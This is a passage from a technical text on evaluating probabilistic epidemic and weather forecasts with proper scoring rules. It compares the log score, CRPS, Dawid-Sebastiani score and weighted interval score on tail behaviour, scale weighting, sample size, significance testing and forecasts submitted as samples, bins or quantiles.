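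A forecaster who knows which score will be used can also adjust the spread of her forecast to suit it. Suppose the past standard deviation was 1, she thinks next season's is equally likely to be half or twice that, and she has to submit a normal distribution. Her best report has a standard deviation of 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. The two differ, even though both scores are proper, because she cannot submit the distribution she believes in, which is a mixture of two normals.

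### What all three scores miss in the far tail

Despite its sensitivity, the log score is not good at finding forecasts with the wrong tail, because outcomes far out in the tail are too rare to affect the average. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail behaviour. Allen, Koh and colleagues showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) that using several scores together does not remove this limitation.

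A mixture of 99.9% forecast A and 0.1% a distribution in which the probability of k or more cases is 1/(k + 1)³ gives 50 or more cases a probability of one in 133 million, whereas A gives them 2 in 10³². If A is the true distribution, the mixture scores at most 0.001 a week worse than A under the log score, because it gives every count at least 99.9% of the probability that A gives it. Its expected score is worse by about 0.000003 under the RPS and 0.00001 under the DSS. An insurer might care a great deal about the difference between these tails, but no realistic number of weeks would be enough to detect it with any of the three scores.

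Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately. They call a forecast tail calibrated if it passes two tests as the threshold for an extreme outcome rises:

- Occurrence: outcomes above the threshold happen as often as the forecasts said they would.
- Severity: among the outcomes above the threshold, the sizes follow the distribution that the forecasts gave for that range.

Suppose B is the truth, and the office checks A with a threshold of 10 cases or more. A gives such weeks a probability of 3.2%, but they happen 9.0% of the time, so the occurrence ratio is 2.8 instead of 1. Among these weeks, A gives a 17% probability of 12 cases or more, but the true share is 43%. A therefore fails both tests. In practice, the evaluator has to choose a threshold high enough to count as extreme but low enough to leave some data.

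A forecast can pass tests of tail calibration without being good. Allen and colleagues give the example of a climatological forecaster, who always issues the long-run distribution and is tail calibrated. They suggest repeating the tests within groups of similar situations, where this forecaster fails.

Forecasts with similarly good average scores can also differ greatly in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained the same neural network 100 times to forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. Each run minimised the CRPS, and the runs differed only in the randomness of the training. All 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration. But for wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second, which occurred about 2.5% of the time, some networks were well calibrated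 and others were poorly calibrated.

The log score is open to the same criticism. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues combined two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the upper tail, and the other calibrated in the upper tail but not overall. The combination with the best mean log score gave the first forecast a weight of 72%. It scored 1.52, better than the 1.53 and 1.58 of the two forecasts alone, but it was calibrated neither overall nor in the upper tail.

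Adding a tail term to the training objective improves tail calibration but can make other aspects of the forecast worse. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the Brier scores at thresholds above a chosen value. When Wessel and colleagues gave it extra weight in training the networks, average tail miscalibration fell by 49% and the ordinary CRPS worsened by 0.11%. When they penalized tail miscalibration directly in a simpler statistical model, it fell by 65%, but the CRPS worsened by almost 5% and overall calibration also worsened.

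Another approach is to keep a proper score but apply it to ratios of the largest observations. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, study quantities with power-law tails, such as insurance claims. For such quantities, the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index, and a higher γ means a heavier tail. The paper divides each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest and scores the ratios against the power law that each forecast implies.

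For example, suppose the five largest claims are 40, 30, 24, 21 and 20, in thousands of euros. Dividing the first four by the fifth gives 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.05. The log score of a ratio x is

ln γ + (1 + 1/γ) · ln x,

and its mean over the four ratios is 0.39 for a forecast with γ = 0.2 and 0.30 for one with γ = 0.5, so the heavier tail ranks first. The mean is lowest when γ equals the average of the logarithms of the ratios, here 0.33. This is the Hill estimator, which statisticians already used to measure tails.

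The method discards most of the data, and its result depends on k. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend trying a range of values of k and using those where the ranking is stable. When they ranked five power laws on car injury claims, one way of splitting the policyholders into groups changed the order. The method also needs a power-law tail, so it cannot rank A and B, whose tails both fall faster than any power of the count.

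## Which observations decide the average score, and how much data it needs

One week with 15 cases can outweigh many ordinary weeks in a mean score, but weeks also contribute unequally when nothing unusual happens. Although all weeks have equal weight, under the CRPS an error in a week with a wide spread of possible outcomes moves the mean far more than an equally serious error in a week with a narrow spread.

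### Errors on two scales

Bolin and Wallin illustrate this with two normally distributed quantities, both with mean 0, whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. They varied the forecast means and standard deviations and calculated the expected average score. The average CRPS was much more sensitive to relative errors in forecasts of the more variable quantity, while the average log score was equally sensitive to errors in either.

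For example, suppose Model 1 doubles the standard deviation of the first quantity and gets the second exactly right. Model 2 gets the first exactly right and overstates the standard deviation of the second by 30%. The divergences for the two errors are:

| Error | Log score | DSS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.2 where the truth is 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.636 | 0.0092 |
| Model 2: 1.3 where the truth is 1 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.0110 |

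The log score and the DSS penalize Model 1 about five and a half times as heavily as Model 2, but the CRPS ranks Model 1 first because Model 1's error is in the quantity that varies less.

The problem arises when evaluators test a spatial model by forecasting each measuring station from the others. Isolated stations are harder to forecast, so their forecasts have larger variances. The average CRPS then depends mostly on these stations, where the model has the least data.

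Many evaluators divide the mean score by that of a reference forecast to get a skill score. This can offset differences in forecasting difficulty, but Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin's definition starts from the true distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A forecaster has the right shape but gets the mean or the standard deviation wrong by a small fraction t of σ. For the scores considered here, the divergence is then approximately s · t², where s depends on the score and on the kind of error. A score is locally scale invariant if s is the same for every μ and σ. For normal distributions, the divergences are approximately:

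| Error | Log score | DSS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wrong by tσ | t²/2 | t² | 0.28 σt² |
| Standard deviation wrong by tσ | t² | 2t² | 0.14 σt² |

Only the CRPS column contains σ. Bolin and Wallin prove that the log score and the DSS are locally scale invariant for a wide range of shapes, and that s is proportional to σ for the CRPS. For the squared error of the forecast mean, s is proportional to σ².

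They considered and rejected a stricter requirement, that the expected score of the true distribution should not depend on σ. Such a score would ignore sharpness, and a forecaster who can narrow the range of outcomes deserves a better score than one who can't.

### Volatile series and busy streets

Unequal weights also waste data. Bolin and Wallin simulated a series whose spread changes over time, as the volatility of share prices does. The outcome at time t is y = e^X · ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each value of X is 0.95 times the previous one plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The forecaster knows X but not the standard deviation of ε.

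They generated 500 series of 600 observations each. For each series, they checked whether each score ranked the correct model ahead of two others, one with the standard deviation of ε set too high and one with it set too low by the same amount. The log score and the scaled CRPS ranked the correct model first almost equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often.

In the long run, X has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the spread of the outcome is often five times larger or smaller than its typical value. The 5% of observations with the largest spread therefore carry about 48% of the weight in the average CRPS, although each observation is equally informative about ε. Bolin and Wallin did not test the DSS, but it would have picked the same model as the log score in every series because all the forecasts were normal.

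Their second application uses pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm. A negative binomial regression forecasts each count from ten characteristics of the street and its surroundings, such as the number of shops and bus stops. Leaving out about 20 of the streets with the highest expected counts halves the average CRPS, while the average scaled CRPS changes much less. The largest CRPS penalties were for streets where the forecast missed by a large absolute amount, and the largest scaled CRPS penalties were for streets where the miss was large relative to the forecast standard deviation.

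The street example is weaker evidence than the simulation because it scores only one model. Comparing two models depends on the difference between their penalties, and a busy street could add a lot to both penalties without changing that difference. The example also falls outside the formal definition, because a negative binomial distribution changes shape as its mean grows.

### When large counts should weigh more

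Bolin and Wallin accept that scale dependence is sometimes useful. Suppose the number of cases in each county follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is proportional to the population. They argue that a locally scale invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so a person in a small county would count for more than a person in a large one.

The effect depends on how one measures the error. Suppose a forecaster overstates the mean by 1% in a county with 100 expected cases and in one with 10,000.

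| Expected cases | Log score divergence | DSS divergence | CRPS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 27 |

For a 1% error in each county, the log score gives the larger county 100 times the weight of the smaller one, and the CRPS gives it almost 1,000 times the weight. The log score is locally scale invariant, but that equalizes only errors of the same number of standard deviations, and a 1% error is a tenth of a standard deviation in the small county and a whole standard deviation in the large one.

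In real epidemics, the standard deviation usually grows faster with the mean than it does under a Poisson distribution, often almost in proportion to the mean. A 1% error is then about the same fraction of a standard deviation in both counties, so the log score weights the two counties about equally.

Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Bracher and colleagues have argued that extra weight on large counts is useful because it emphasizes the situations that matter most for public health. But a score dominated by the peak of an epidemic gives little information about whether a model can predict the next wave while counts are still low.

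### Scoring the logarithm of the counts

As a remedy, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes log-transforming both the outcome and the forecast distribution before computing the CRPS. The score stays proper because the transformation only changes the quantity being forecast.

On the logarithmic scale, the absolute error is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. A point forecast of 50 cases when 100 occur has an error of 0.69, as does a forecast of 5,000 when 10,000 occur. The CRPS of the logarithms therefore works like a relative error for probabilistic forecasts.

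Scoring on the logarithmic scale also measures how well a forecast captured the growth of an epidemic. Suppose a district has 1,000 cases now and cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 1,492 in two weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of −0.1 predicts 819 cases and misses by 673. One who assumes 0.5 predicts 2,718 and misses by 1,226. Both were wrong about the growth rate by 0.3, but the second forecaster's absolute error is almost twice as large. On the logarithmic scale both errors are 0.6, which is the error in the growth rate times the two weeks.

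The third argument is that a transformation can give large and small districts about the same weight. The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is its standard deviation divided by √π. If the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, taking logarithms makes the expected CRPS roughly constant. For Poisson counts, taking square roots does the same.

Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths that seven models submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. They used the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS. For cases two weeks ahead, the penalty grew with the 0.88th power of the median forecast, so it was about 7.5 times as large when the median was ten times as large. After a log transformation, the penalty hardly depended on the size of the count and was slightly higher for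 small counts.

The change affected which mistakes decided the average score. On the original scale, forecasts that kept rising after a peak contributed a large share of the penalty. On the logarithmic scale, failures to predict an upswing from low numbers contributed more. The models' rankings on single forecasts were mostly similar on the two scales, but their rankings by average score differed considerably. The Hub's own ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales.

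The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the evaluator has to add a small number first. Bosse and colleagues added 1. Adding 0.001 instead gave the smallest countries the largest weight, and adding a very large number gave weights close to those on the original scale.

Taking the logarithm of the CRPS values after scoring makes the score improper, and in a simulation it favoured overconfident models. Dividing forecasts by the count that later occurred can also make the score improper, but dividing by the population or by an earlier count does not.

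The log score ranks forecasters the same way on the original and logarithmic scales, but the DSS may not. The mean and variance of the logarithm of a count depend on the whole forecast distribution, so two forecasts with the same DSS on the original scale can have different ones on the logarithmic scale.

### How many weeks a comparison needs

With enough data, a strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first. If the weekly differences between the two forecasters' penalties have mean m and standard deviation s, their average over n independent weeks has a standard error of s/√n. The ratio m/s therefore determines how many weeks it takes to identify the better forecast, and it does not depend on the units of the score.

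For forecasts A and B, a normal approximation gives the number of weeks needed for a 95% chance that the true distribution has the better mean score:

| True distribution | Log score | RPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 63 | 74 | 95 |

The log score needs the fewest weeks in both cases, as expected when one of the candidates is exactly right. The DSS needs equally few if A is true, but the most if B is true. High counts are more common under B, and because the DSS grows with the square of the forecast error, they make its weekly differences erratic.

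### A simulation with five forecasters

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, tested how the amount of data affects rankings when most forecasters are slightly wrong. In the first part of their simulation, they drew each outcome from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3 and a mean that varied around 25. In the second part, they drew it from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail, with a mean that varied in the same way.

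Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared five forecasters using the absolute error, the squared error, the CRPS and the log score, first on 1,000 cases and then on 1 million. One forecaster always issued the true distribution. The other four each used the mean and standard deviation of 300 earlier values from that distribution to fit a normal, a non-central t, a log-normal or a Gumbel distribution.

When the true distribution was normal and there were 1 million cases, every score ranked the two normal forecasts best and the Gumbel forecast worst. With 1,000 cases, every score still ranked the true distribution first, but the absolute error and the CRPS ranked the log-normal forecast second, ahead of the fitted normal one. Only the log score gave the same order as with 1 million cases.

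When the true distribution was Gumbel and there were 1 million cases, the scores again agreed, with the two Gumbel forecasts first and the normal forecast last. With 1,000 cases, the absolute error and the CRPS ranked the true distribution third, behind the fitted Gumbel and the t forecasts. The log score again gave the same order as it did with 1 million cases.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen attribute the log score's success to its large penalties for outliers, which make it more sensitive to the shape of a distribution. An approximate calculation for the normal and log-normal forecasts supports this. If the observations come from a normal distribution, the log score needs about 500 cases to have a 95% chance of ranking the normal forecast first, and the CRPS needs about 2,000. With 1,000 cases, the CRPS would rank the log-normal forecast first about one time in eight.

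The advantage does not always hold. For the fitted normal and Gumbel forecasts, the ratio m/s is about 0.11 under both scores, so both need about the same amount of data. The log score's differences are larger on average here, but they are also noisier because the Gumbel forecast receives a few very large penalties for low outcomes, to which it gives almost no probability.

The log score's perfect record at 1,000 cases was also partly luck. The fitted normal forecast differs from the true one only because its parameters were estimated from 300 values, and the log score would rank those two correctly in about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen report only one such sample for each true distribution.

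The study did not compute the DSS, which could not have reproduced the large-sample ranking of the forecasts. The fitted normal, log-normal and Gumbel forecasts have the same mean and variance by construction, so they have the same DSS in every case, and more data would not separate them.

A separate check of calibration detected some of the faults earlier than the CRPS did. For each case, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen calculated the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the true distribution was normal and there were 1,000 cases, a chi-squared test for evenness rejected the Gumbel, t and log-normal forecasts, including the log-normal forecast that the CRPS had ranked second.

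### More data does not settle every ranking

The scores in the simulation agreed at 1 million cases, but this is not guaranteed. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* tests five forecasters on 10,000 cases. A product's lifetime is the sum of three random stages averaging 3, 2 and 1 months, and the forecasters differ in how many of these stages they know in advance.

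| Stages known | Forecast of the rest | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 1.374 | 2.275 |
| First | Correct | 0.949 | 1.858 |
| First two | Correct | 0.495 | 0.992 |
| First two | Half as long as the truth on average | 0.576 | 1.290 |
| First two | Three times as long as the truth on average | 1.001 | 1.429 |

Both scores rank the best-informed correct forecaster first. The CRPS ranks the correct but less informed forecaster in the second row ahead of the overoptimistic one in the last row, while the log score ranks them the other way round. Both differences are statistically significant, so collecting more cases would only confirm the difference in ranking.

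The Brier scores at single thresholds partly explain this. When forecasting whether the product will fail within a given time, the overoptimistic forecaster has the better Brier score for times up to about 6.5 months, and the less informed one has the better score beyond 7 months. A user who has to decide within the first six months should prefer the forecaster that the CRPS ranks lower.

### Ten questions per expert

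Forecasters often answer far fewer than 1,000 questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyse 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. Each expert answered between 7 and 21 questions with known answers, and gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. The questions within a study can have different units, so an average CRPS would depend on whether a length was in metres or kilometres.

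Nane and Cooke remove the units by replacing each outcome with v, the probability the expert assigned to values at or below it. They score v against a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which gives a CRPS of 1/3 − v + v². They acknowledge that this version is not proper. The penalty is lowest when the outcome falls on the expert's median, however wide the forecast was, so an expert who gives far too wide ranges around good medians scores better than a calibrated one.

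They therefore use it to test calibration, and compare this test with the one in the Classical Model, an established method for weighting experts. The Classical Model's test counts how many outcomes fell between each pair of percentiles and compares the counts with the expected 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The CRPS test was more lenient on average. It also doesn't detect a consistent bias. An outcome at the 40th percentile gets the same score as one at the 60th, so an expert whose answers are always somewhat too high gets the same result as one whose errors go both ways.

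The CRPS version was somewhat better at finding experts whose medians were close to the truth. Among 326 experts with moderate percentage errors, the rank correlation between calibration and percentage error was −0.26 for the CRPS version and −0.15 for the Classical Model. Both correlations are weak. Neither calibration measure is an ordinary average of one of the three proper scores, so we can't tell from this study which of those scores works best with ten questions.

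Experts should answer the same questions. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in v, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. If each expert had answered different questions, differences in difficulty would have hidden the differences in skill.

### Testing a difference in scores

A paired test compares two forecasters on the same cases by taking the difference between their penalties in each case and testing whether the mean difference is zero. In Held and Meyer's Swiss influenza data, the count model's mean log score was better than the time series model's by 0.02 a week over 213 weeks. Assuming the weeks were independent, that difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the weekly differences had a standard deviation below about 0.15.

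Pairing the scores case by case gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two forecasters, because both tend to score badly on the same cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen plot a separate 95% interval for each forecaster's mean score. When the true distribution is normal and there are 1,000 cases, the interval for a mean CRPS extends about 0.075 on each side, but the fitted normal and Gumbel forecasts differ by only 0.02, so their intervals overlap heavily. The interval for the paired difference extends only 0.011 on each side, so a paired test would detect the difference. For the log score, the separate intervals just avoid overlapping, since the means differ by 0.19 and the intervals extend about 0.04 on each side for the normal forecast and 0.13 for the Gumbel forecast.

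The usual paired test for time series is the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error:

t = √n · (mean score of F − mean score of G) / σ̂

Here σ̂² estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between weeks. If the two forecasters are equally good under the chosen score, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution for large n. A value below −1.96 favours F at the 5% level, and a value above 1.96 favours G.

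Forecasts made several weeks ahead overlap, so an unexpected outbreak affects several of them in a row. For forecasts k weeks ahead, a common choice of σ̂² is the variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at lags of 1 to k − 1 weeks. For example, if two-week-ahead differences have a correlation of 0.3 from one week to the next, σ̂² is 1.6 times as large as it would be without correlation, so the evaluator needs 60% more weeks for the same precision. A related test by Hering and Genton allows for correlation between places.

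The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which does not rely on a normal distribution. She draws n of the observed differences at random with replacement, calculates their mean, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these means is an interval for the true difference. If the differences are correlated in time, she can draw blocks of consecutive weeks instead of single weeks.

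Neither method helps if a forecaster has an infinite log score, because the mean difference is then infinite too. A few extreme but finite differences can also inflate the variance so much that the test is not significant, even though the forecaster with the extreme penalties may have made a serious mistake.

Unequal weights also reduce the power of a paired test, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, simulated outcomes from exponential distributions whose mean varied from case to case. One forecaster knew each mean, and the other overstated it by a fixed factor. Across 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, a paired t-test detected the better forecaster more often with the scaled CRPS than with the ordinary CRPS. Greater variation in the means reduced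 the test's power with the ordinary CRPS but not with the scaled CRPS. It would not reduce the power with the log score or the DSS either, because under both scores the difference between these two forecasters depends only on the ratio of the outcome to its true mean.

An evaluator can also test a single forecaster by comparing the mean score with its expected value if the forecasts are correct. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen mention such tests by Wei and colleagues, who use the DSS for joint normal forecasts of several quantities. For a single count, suppose a forecaster issues A every week. If A is right, the squared standardised error averages 1. If B is the truth, it averages 2, and after 52 weeks the expected excess is 4.9 standard errors. The expected excess is 4.5 standard errors with the log score and 4.1 with the RPS.

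The DSS version can miss a wrong mean when the forecast's variance is inflated to match. If A is the truth, a forecast with mean 7 and variance 9 also has an average squared standardised error of exactly 1, so it passes the test however many weeks of data the evaluator collects. A paired comparison with A would reveal that it is worse.

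## Scoring forecasts given as samples, bins or quantiles

The calculations so far assume that the health office knows the forecast probability of every count, but often it knows less. A team that simulates an epidemic may submit 1,000 simulated counts. The US flu forecasting challenge asked for the probabilities of ranges of values, called bins. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the US, asked for 23 quantiles (the 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding). The format may determine which scores the office can use.

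### The log score of simulated counts

Estimating the log score from the share of simulated counts that equal the outcome can give an infinite score to a correct forecast. Suppose the outcome had a true probability of 0.1%, and a forecaster submits 1,000 draws from exactly the right distribution. On average one draw matches, but the chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and her log score is then infinite. The finite scores also depend on luck. One match gives the correct value of 6.91, two give 6.21 and three give 5.81.

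With 10,000 draws, the chance that no draw matches the outcome falls to 0.005%, but rarer outcomes can still go unmatched and make the score infinite. If outcomes follow B (the negative binomial forecast) and a forecaster submits 1,000 draws from B every week, she gets an infinite score about once in 500 weeks. An evaluator who scores 50 districts each week would see one about every ten weeks.

A common remedy is a kernel density estimate, which replaces each draw xᵢ by a narrow bell curve and averages the m curves:

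f̂(y) = (1/m) · Σ φ((y − xᵢ)/h)/h

Here φ is the standard normal density and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curves. The method assumes that the forecast has a smooth density and that h suits it. Counts have no density, so the estimate can depend heavily on the number of draws. A standard rule of thumb sets h proportional to the spread of the draws and to m^(−1/5). For 1,000 draws from A, the Poisson forecast, h is about 0.6 and the estimate at 5 cases is about 0.171, close to the true probability of 0.175. For 100,000 draws, h falls to 0.24, the curves around neighbouring counts hardly overlap, and the estimate rises to 0.295. The forecaster improves her log score from 1.77 to 1.22 just by submitting more draws, although the exact value is 1.74.

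The estimate is also poor in the tails, because a normal curve falls off quickly. If the largest of 1,000 draws from A is a single 14 and 20 cases occur, the estimated log score is about 58, while the exact score is 15.1.

The method is more reasonable for continuous quantities, but it needs many draws. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, estimated all three scores from samples of 10 to 100,000 draws, 500 times at each size. With few draws, the estimated log score was the furthest from its exact value.

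Averaging conditional distributions works better, but the forecaster has to supply more. For forecast B, which is a Poisson forecast with an uncertain rate, the evaluator can take the simulated rates λᵢ and average the Poisson probabilities:

f̂(y) = (1/m) · Σ e^(−λᵢ) · λᵢ^y / y!

The estimate from simulated rates is never zero. For 15 cases, which have a probability of 0.37% under B, an estimate from 1,000 simulated rates has a typical error of about 10%. Counting how many of 1,000 simulated counts equal 15 has a typical error of about 52%. The method works only if the model has a formula for the probability of a count given its parameters and the forecaster provides the simulated parameters. A simulation that follows individual people from one infection to the next usually has no such formula.

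### The CRPS and the DSS from draws

The CRPS (which equals the RPS for counts) is easier to compute from draws because it does not need a density. The evaluator puts the draws into the distance formula:

CRPS = (1/m) · Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2m²)] · Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For example, if the draws are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 and the observed count is 7, the average distance from the draws to the outcome is 2.6 and half the average distance between draws is 1.28, so the score is 2.6 − 1.28 = 1.32.

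That is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each of the five values a probability of 20%. As an estimate of the CRPS of the distribution that produced the draws, it is too high on average, because the double sum also compares each draw with itself, and those m distances are always zero. Replacing m² with m(m − 1) removes the bias, which makes half the average distance 1.6 and the score 1.00. Meteorologists call this version the fair CRPS.

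The correction matters for small samples. Without it, a forecaster who submits m draws from A has an expected penalty 1.25/m higher than one who submits A itself. If A is the true distribution, the expected penalty is about 0.062 higher for 20 draws from A than for A itself, but only 0.046 higher for the full distribution B. B would therefore rank ahead of the sample from A unless that sample had at least 28 draws.

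The correction assumes that the values are independent random draws, so a forecaster who picks them by hand can exploit it. If she submits only 0 and 1,000, their average distance to any outcome between them is 500. The corrected formula subtracts 500 and gives her a score of 0, the best possible, while the uncorrected formula gives her at least 250. The uncorrected formula is therefore safer when forecasters choose the values themselves, while the corrected one suits weather models and other simulations with few runs.

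The DSS is easier still, since it needs only the sample mean and variance. For a single count, a hundred draws are usually enough, unless the forecast has a long upper tail that makes the sample variance erratic. Joint forecasts need far more. For a correct forecast of d districts, the second term of the DSS should average d. But if the forecast is normal and the evaluator estimates its mean and covariance matrix from m draws, the term averages

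d · (1 + 1/m) · (m − 1)/(m − d − 2).

| Draws | 1 district (should be 1) | 50 districts (should be 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.05 | 375 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 53 |

With 51 or 52 draws for 50 districts, the average is infinite. A correct forecast given as 100 draws would look badly overconfident.

### Bins and the FluSight challenge

FluSight is the flu forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its forecasters gave a probability to each bin of possible values, for example for the percentage of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness. The log score suits this format, as long as every forecaster uses the same bins. But it is infinite if a forecaster gives zero to the bin that occurs, so FluSight set a floor of −10. (FluSight treated scores as rewards, so as a penalty the floor is a cap of 10.)

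Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the log score is no longer proper with this floor. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes that an outbreak has a probability of 0.01%. Her expected penalty for reporting this honestly is

0.0001 · 9.21 + 0.9999 · 0.0001 = 0.00102.

If the forecaster reports zero, her penalty is 10 when the outbreak happens and nothing otherwise, so her expected penalty is 0.0001 · 10 = 0.00100. She therefore does better by reporting zero.

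The same holds for any bin with a small enough probability q. Reporting zero for the bin raises her expected penalty by q · (10 + ln q), and sharing q among the other bins lowers the penalty by about q. Reporting zero is therefore better if ln q is below −9, or q is below about 0.012%.

The incentive is weak, because a forecaster who believes A would gain less than 0.0001 a week by reporting zero probability for 16 or more cases. The arbitrary choice of cap is a bigger problem because it can decide a ranking. In a season of 30 weeks, one outcome that a forecast ruled out adds 0.33 to its mean score under a cap of 10 and 0.67 under a cap of 20. For comparison, A leads B by 0.36 in a week with 5 cases.

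Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight also used a multibin score, which counted the probability of nearby bins as well:

multibin score = −ln(sum of the probabilities of all bins within d bins of the outcome)

The tolerance was half a percentage point for influenza-like illness. The aim was to measure "accuracy of practical significance", and Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners find the score easier to interpret. But it is improper, and the incentive to misreport can be strong. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 4, 5 and 6 cases are equally likely, and the tolerance is one case. If she reports this, the bins within the tolerance have a total probability of 2/3 when 4 or 6 cases occur and 1 when 5 occur, so her expected penalty is 0.27. If she instead reports 5 cases with certainty, though she gives that count a probability of only one third, her penalty is zero whichever of the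 three counts occurs.

Bracher and colleagues compared the scores of 26 FluSight models from the 2016/17 season. Two models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, did fairly well under the CRPS and the multibin score but exceptionally badly under the log score with the floor, because their forecasts were too narrow and their tails too light. The three best models were the same under every score. The CRPS agreed well with the multibin score, so a proper score can be similarly lenient towards near misses.

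### Quantiles and the weighted interval score

During the COVID-19 pandemic, case and death counts varied so much between places and weeks that a common set of bins was impractical. The Forecast Hub therefore asked for the median and the two ends of 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%.

To score one interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, evaluators can use the interval score:

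IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval, if y lies outside it)

The 80% interval of forecast A runs from 2 to 8 cases, and α is 0.2. The score is 6 if 5 cases occur and 6 + 10 · 2 = 26 if 10 occur. The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit u by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and reduces the penalty for missing the interval by 2/α times that amount if the outcome is above u. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval.

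The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½)

This equals the average, over all the reported quantiles, of

2 · [1(y ≤ q) − τ] · (q − y),

where q is the forecast's quantile at level τ. The CRPS is the integral of the same expression over all levels from 0 to 1, so the WIS approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows. With the Hub's 23 quantiles, forecast A has a WIS of 0.45 if 5 cases occur and 3.36 if 10 occur, compared with an RPS of 0.51 and 3.80. The WIS is lower because the Hub added four levels near 0 and 1, and they have small penalties here. Among the 26 FluSight models, the mean WIS and the mean CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

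Evaluators can also split the WIS into the width of the intervals and the penalties for forecasts that were too high or too low. In the 2016/17 season, two FluSight models, KCDE and SARIMA, had intervals of similar width one week ahead, but more of SARIMA's intervals missed the outcome, so its mean WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE.

The WIS depends only on the reported quantiles and the observed outcome, so two forecasts with the same 23 quantiles always get the same score, even if one has a much heavier tail beyond the 99% quantile.

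That missing tail is also why quantiles cannot give a log score. An evaluator could interpolate between two quantiles but would have to guess beyond the last one. Suppose the 99% quantile is 11 cases and 20 occur. The log score is 15.1 if the tail falls like that of A, but 10.8 if the remaining 1% halves with each further case. Such outcomes are too common to ignore. Bracher and colleagues point out that, with over 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome outside its 98% intervals every week. The DSS has the same problem, since the variance also depends on the tail.

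### Forecasts F and G

Bracher and colleagues use two negative binomial forecasts, F and G, to show how the WIS and the log score can disagree. F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means.

| Score | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 9.37 | 9.69 |
| WIS | 105.3 | 88.9 |
| DSS | 24.5 | 23.4 |

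The log score prefers F, whose wider distribution gave 190 more probability. The WIS prefers G, which lay closer to the outcome, and so does the DSS. (The WIS values are those in Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*. The original article gave 103.9 and 87.8.)

Bracher and colleagues argue that G would have been more useful if the forecasts were for hospital beds. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both fall far short of 190, so G's advantage is modest. F's advantage under the log score is also small, since F gave the outcome only about 1.4 times the probability that G did. They accept that the log score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

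### What current software computes for counts

Three R packages cover most of these cases. The current releases are surveillance 1.26.1 (July 2026; CRAN's *surveillance* page), scoringRules 1.1.3 (September 2024; Jordan, Krueger and colleagues) and scoringutils 2.3.0 (September 2026; Bosse, Abbott and colleagues).

| Package | Forecast given as | Log score | RPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
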